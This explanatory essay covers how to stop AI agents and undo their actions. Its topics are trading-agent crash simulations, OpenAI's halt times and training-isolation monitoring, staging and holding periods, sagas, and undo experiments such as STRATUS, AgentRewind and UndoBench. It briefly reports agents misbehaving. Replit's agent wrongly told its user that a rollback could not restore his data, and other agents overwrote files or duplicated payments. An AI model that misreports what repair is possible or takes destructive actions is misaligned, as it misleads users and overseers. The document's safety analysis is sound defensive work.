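*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gave three language models a fake headline about a stock they held, and all three sold everything. The paper then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. In a separate test without a fake headline, agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

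The pause that US exchanges apply to single stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. The 15-second wait before a pause may explain this, since the simulated agents all sold within one round of decisions. Two other measures did prevent the crashes: an automatic halt that froze an agent's orders without waiting for the model to respond, and a firm loss limit enforced outside the model.

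These results come from a simulation in which each agent sold everything in a single order, so a real market might behave differently. Still, they suggest that a market-wide pause would be a poor substitute for limits on each agent, as it was at Knight. Few designers seem to have provided such limits. The researchers reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found none described as having a way to halt trading without first waiting for the model. The seven with published code had no loss or position limits outside the model.

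### OpenAI's 35-second halt

AI developers have begun to set time limits for stopping their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out its arrangements for research, use inside the company and public release. In research, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Models in training have no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet anyway.

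The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the instruction, so they cover only the last part of the response time. At Knight's average rate of trading, even 35 seconds would have meant about 52,000 executions and a loss of around $6 million.

OpenAI also has a time limit for the decision. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process concerned, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Confusion among the staff therefore leads to a halt, whereas at Knight trading continued until someone found enough evidence to stop it.

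Half an hour is two-thirds of the time Knight's router ran out of control. That may be reasonable for a slow training process that cannot reach the outside world, but it would be far too long for an agent that can delete a database in seconds. Stopping a model's output also may not stop everything it has started. A program it launched on another computer could keep running, and an e-mail it has sent will still arrive.

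## How can an AI agent's actions be made recoverable?

Stopping an agent sooner and capping its speed reduce the number of actions that need repair. A company can also lengthen the recovery window by delaying when actions become final, or make reversal easier by saving in advance whatever the repair will need.

Few agents have such protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, is rarer still.

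### Three classes of action

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. If an agent edits a private file and a program has kept the old version, the program can put it back.

For other actions, the best remedy is a compensating action at a known cost. For example, an agent that has booked the wrong hotel can cancel the booking and pay a fee.

An irreversible action has no adequate remedy. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, deleting the sent message does not remove the list from the stranger's computer.

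*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full. Whoever carries out the repair must already have permission to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

A tool's name does not show whether its action meets these conditions. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab that contains unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text from an editor with formatting.

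They also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible, 31 exactly restorable and 18 open to compensation. They labelled the other 39 hard to recover from, for example because the repair needed another person. The researchers drafted these labels with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, his ratings matched the drafts for only 75. He rated 67 as harder to undo and six as easier, so the draft labels may understate how hard the tools' actions are to undo.

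### Staging, holding and saving copies

Staging means preparing a change without letting it take effect. Suppose an agent updates a shop's prices. It writes the new prices to a copy of the price list, and a program checks the copy before the shop replaces the old list with it in one step. If the check fails, the shop discards the copy and no customer sees a wrong price.

A holding period suits actions that become irreversible as soon as they leave the company. When the agent requests a payment or an e-mail, a separate program queues the request and releases it after a fixed time, or once the rest of the task has succeeded.

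*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a program of the latter kind that sits between agents and their tools. In its example, an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car, then sends the traveller a confirmation e-mail. The bookings go through immediately, because the program can cancel them later. The program queues the e-mail and notifies the agent that it is waiting. It sends the e-mail once all the steps have succeeded and any earlier work on the same booking is finished. If the flight booking fails, the program cancels the other bookings and discards the e-mail.

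A snapshot is a saved copy of files or data from before an action. It makes repair easier because nobody has to reconstruct what was there, and it does not delay the action. It works only where the company can restore the old state. Restoring a 9:29 a.m. snapshot of Knight's accounts, for example, would not have returned the shares Knight bought to their sellers.

### A thousand mistaken refunds

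Suppose a retailer's agent misreads the refund policy and issues 1,000 refunds of $50 to customers who are not entitled to them. It issues 20 a minute, from 9:00 to 9:50. Without a hold, each payment leaves immediately, and the retailer has to ask for the money back. Assume 70 percent of the customers repay and each case costs $5 to handle.

With a one-hour hold, the retailer pays the first refund at 10:00. Staff who discover the error before then can stop the agent, cancel the queue and lose nothing. If they act at 10:20, the retailer has already paid the 400 refunds requested before 9:20 but can still cancel the other 600.

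| Staff stop the agent and the queue at | Paid without a hold | Cost | Paid with a one-hour hold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | 600 | $12,000 | 0 | $0 |
| 9:55 | 1,000 | $20,000 | 0 | $0 |
| 10:20 | 1,000 | $20,000 | 400 | $8,000 |
| 10:50 | 1,000 | $20,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 |

While the hold is still releasing refunds, the number paid follows a simple rule:

Mistaken refunds paid = rate × (response time − length of hold)

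At 10:20 the response time is 80 minutes, so the retailer has paid 20 × (80 − 60) = 400. A hold therefore gives people a fixed amount of extra time, however fast the agent works.

The extra time is useful only if a person or program checks the queue. At Knight, warnings went unread for 89 minutes, which is longer than this hold. A program could compare the queue's total with a normal morning's refunds and stop the release if the total is far too high.

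To get this protection, the retailer has to delay every genuine refund by an hour, which most customers would hardly notice. A trading firm could not accept the same delay, because prices move during that hour.

### Undoing a long sequence

A database can treat several changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This is hard to arrange across separate companies because, for example, a hotel will not lock its records while an agent finishes negotiating with an airline.

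In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method called the saga. As *SagaLLM* (2025) explains, a saga divides a long operation into smaller, self-contained transactions and pairs each with a compensating transaction that reverses its effect if a later step fails.

Suppose an agent books a hotel, then a car, and then fails to book a flight. The saga program cancels the car and then the hotel. It works backwards because a later step may depend on an earlier one, for example if the car was discounted for guests of that hotel. The traveller ends up with no bookings and perhaps a cancellation fee.

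Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can act on it before the program reverses it. If the agent booked the last room, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and cancelling the booking does not bring that guest back.

A saga also cannot undo a step that lacks a compensating action. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with tasks that ended in an e-mail. They made the tasks fail in five ways, 100 times each, so no e-mail should have gone out in any of the 500 trials.

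| Method | E-mails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Return to a saved point and repeat the steps | 200 |
| Atomix, with the e-mail held | 0 |
| Atomix, with the e-mail wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

Despite the hold, Atomix delivered the e-mail in all 500 trials where it should have gone out. Two other designs that held the e-mail also let no unwanted e-mails through, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows that the hold depends on the developer classifying each action correctly, since one wrong label disabled it.

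A hold gives less protection when a task contains two irreversible actions. Suppose an agent must pay both of two suppliers or neither. The program holding the payments has to release one before the other, and the second may fail after the first has been sent. Mohammadi and colleagues concluded that no program placed between the agent and its tools can prevent this. The payment services would have to support committing both payments together.

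### Experiments with undo

Early work on undo for language-model agents focused on design. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the action in advance, so a system could let an agent act first if its user could reverse the result. For irreversible actions, they proposed limiting the agent's access instead.

Their program could undo an action in two ways. It could ask the language model to write a command that reverses the original one, or keep earlier versions of the files or hold a database transaction open until the user approved it. The model-written command was more flexible but wasn't guaranteed to work, so the program could first test the command and its reversal on a small mock database isolated from the real one.

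Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured how much undo helped their agents repair faults in simulated cloud services. Before each attempt, the system recorded the state of the service. A repair agent then ran up to 20 commands, and the system scored the service's health from its alerts, breaches of service commitments and failed machines. If the service had crashed or its score had worsened, a separate undo component reversed the commands, starting with the last. The system refused commands it could not reverse or replaced them with ones it could, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

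With GPT-4o, the system repaired nine of 13 faults. It repaired three when the agents could retry but not undo their changes, so that each attempt began from whatever the last one had left behind, and two when they had only one attempt. Undo mattered more than retries in this test, although 13 faults is a small sample. The design also assumed that nobody else was changing the service at the same time, and it could not undo every effect outside the cloud platform.

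In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, giving a newer model, GPT-5.4, 82 engineering tasks with at least five requirements each. An agent that made no progress could choose an earlier point in its work. A program then restored the files and the agent's record of the task to that point, and added a note about what had gone wrong. The success rate rose from 62.2 to 87.8 percent.

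In one task, an agent running a weaker model used a wrong setting and overwrote six test files that were meant to contain faults. Without rewind, it created new faulty files, but they did not match the originals and it failed the task. With rewind, the agent made the same mistake but returned to the point just before it and finished the task.

To separate recovery from general ability, the researchers also took 50 stuck attempts and made two identical copies of each. One copy continued and the other could rewind. Continuing rescued 8 percent of the attempts and rewinding rescued 30 percent, so most stayed stuck even with rewinding.

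The program restored only files in the agent's workspace and could not undo a network request or a change in an outside service. After each submission, the test also identified the first requirement the agent had not met, which is help the agent would often lack at work.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that affect outside services. In its main experiment, an action succeeded but the confirmation never arrived. For example, an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription and the connection drops. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, the customer pays twice.

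The researchers ran 12 simulated business tasks in paired runs, one normal and one with this fault. Two small open models completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs. When a normal run succeeded, the model recovered from the fault in the paired run only 46.7 percent of the time.

Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2 percent of normal runs. When they simply retried after a fault, they recovered in 21.5 percent of the cases they could normally complete, and they duplicated an action in 58.4 percent of all faulty runs. Recovering from a fault is therefore a different ability from doing the task, and a newer model is not necessarily better at it.

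The most effective remedy, applied outside the model, was to give each request an identifying key and have the receiving service ignore any repeat with the same key. When all 12 services did this, the commercial models recovered 97.2 percent of the time and duplicated nothing.

Faults that struck halfway through an action were harder to recover from. In the four tasks where the researchers tested them, plain retries never succeeded, and checking the state of the service before retrying succeeded 25.9 percent of the time. The agent sometimes could not see the half-finished state or had no permitted way to repair it.

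Sah and colleagues did not test sagas, faults during a compensating action, or several faults at once, but their result still matters for the retailer. If the retailer recovers the mistaken refunds by charging customers' cards and a confirmation goes missing, a retry could charge a customer twice. The retailer can avoid this by using the original refund's number as the key for the new charge, provided that the payment service rejects repeated keys.

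### Who should carry out the recovery?

These experiments give little reason to let an agent improvise a repair for its own error, even though it has the context of what it was trying to do. Continuing from a damaged state rarely worked in either *STRATUS* or *AgentRewind*. An agent may also be wrong about which repairs are possible, as Replit's was when it told its user that a rollback could not restore his data.

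The successful designs divided the work. In *AgentRewind*, the model chose the point to return to and ordinary code restored it. In *STRATUS*, the undo component worked back through a list of recorded actions, and Chen and colleagues described it as "arguably not intelligent". That simplicity helps in an emergency because engineers can test the program beforehand and know what it will do. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) supports a similar separation, in which a model's proposal never counts as authority to carry it out.

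People are still necessary where recovery involves a choice, such as whether a retailer should pursue 1,000 customers for $50 each or accept the loss to keep their goodwill. But people can also make mistakes during a repair, as Knight's engineers did when their untested rollback spread the fault.

A rule like the one in *STRATUS* would have required Knight to measure the router's behaviour before and after the repair, and to reverse the repair if the behaviour got worse. Knight could also have tried the repair on one of the seven working servers first, so that a failure would have left the other six unharmed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends such a trial before an agent's change to its own configuration becomes permanent, but does not test the proposal on a real agent. At Knight, a trial would have taken time while the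 losses grew, so disconnecting the router first would have been better.

A company can avoid that dilemma by testing its repairs before it needs them. *POLAR* (2026) criticises both *SagaLLM* and *STRATUS* because people can check a rollback's path only after the system has run it. The isolated trial in *GoEX* partly answers this objection, since it compares the state after the undo with the state before the original action. But the trial can miss faults that its mock data doesn't trigger. A mock version of Knight's router without flagged orders would have shown the old code working correctly.

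The retailer's safest option is probably to stop the agent first, then have a tested program cancel the refunds still in the queue. The agent could help identify which refunds were mistaken. A person would then approve any charge to a customer, starting with a small batch.

### The costs of recovery

Recovery takes time even when it works. *STRATUS* averaged 812 seconds per fault with undo and retries, compared with 73 seconds for a single attempt. If a service is down, customers wait while the system tries and reverses one repair after another.

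Asking people for approval adds another delay. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, requiring approval before any action that was neither harmless nor exactly reversible. The rules would have produced 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. People who see so many requests may start to approve them without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings.

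Saved versions take up storage, and the cost grows with the amount of data and the time the company keeps it. Patil and colleagues suggested saving at selected points instead of after every action. This uses less storage, but rolling back to the last saved point also removes any correct work the agent has done since.

A rollback can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then restored the original version. The colleague's edit disappeared in all eight trials. A program that merged the versions instead kept the colleague's edit and removed the agent's in the four trials where the edits were in different paragraphs. Where both edits had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

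In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted the row, yet the database then looked as it had at the start. A check that only compares the restored state with the original would count this as a success. Similarly, the retailer should not restore its accounts from a 9:00 snapshot, because it would lose the record of every genuine sale since then.

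The least visible drawback is false confidence. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a developer can always restore an agent's memory to an earlier point but can only partly restore the outside world. Restoring one without the other can be harmful. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's memory but left its changed files in place, its success rate was 43.9 percent, compared with 62.2 percent with no rewind. The agent was probably working from a record that no longer matched the files.

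Even a documented undo command can be incomplete. Waghmare and Sufi tested the standard way of reversing a saved change in Git, a widely used program for tracking versions of files. It worked in ordinary cases, but when the agent was partway through combining two versions, the command restored the files and lost the record that the combination was unfinished. They concluded that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act without approval.
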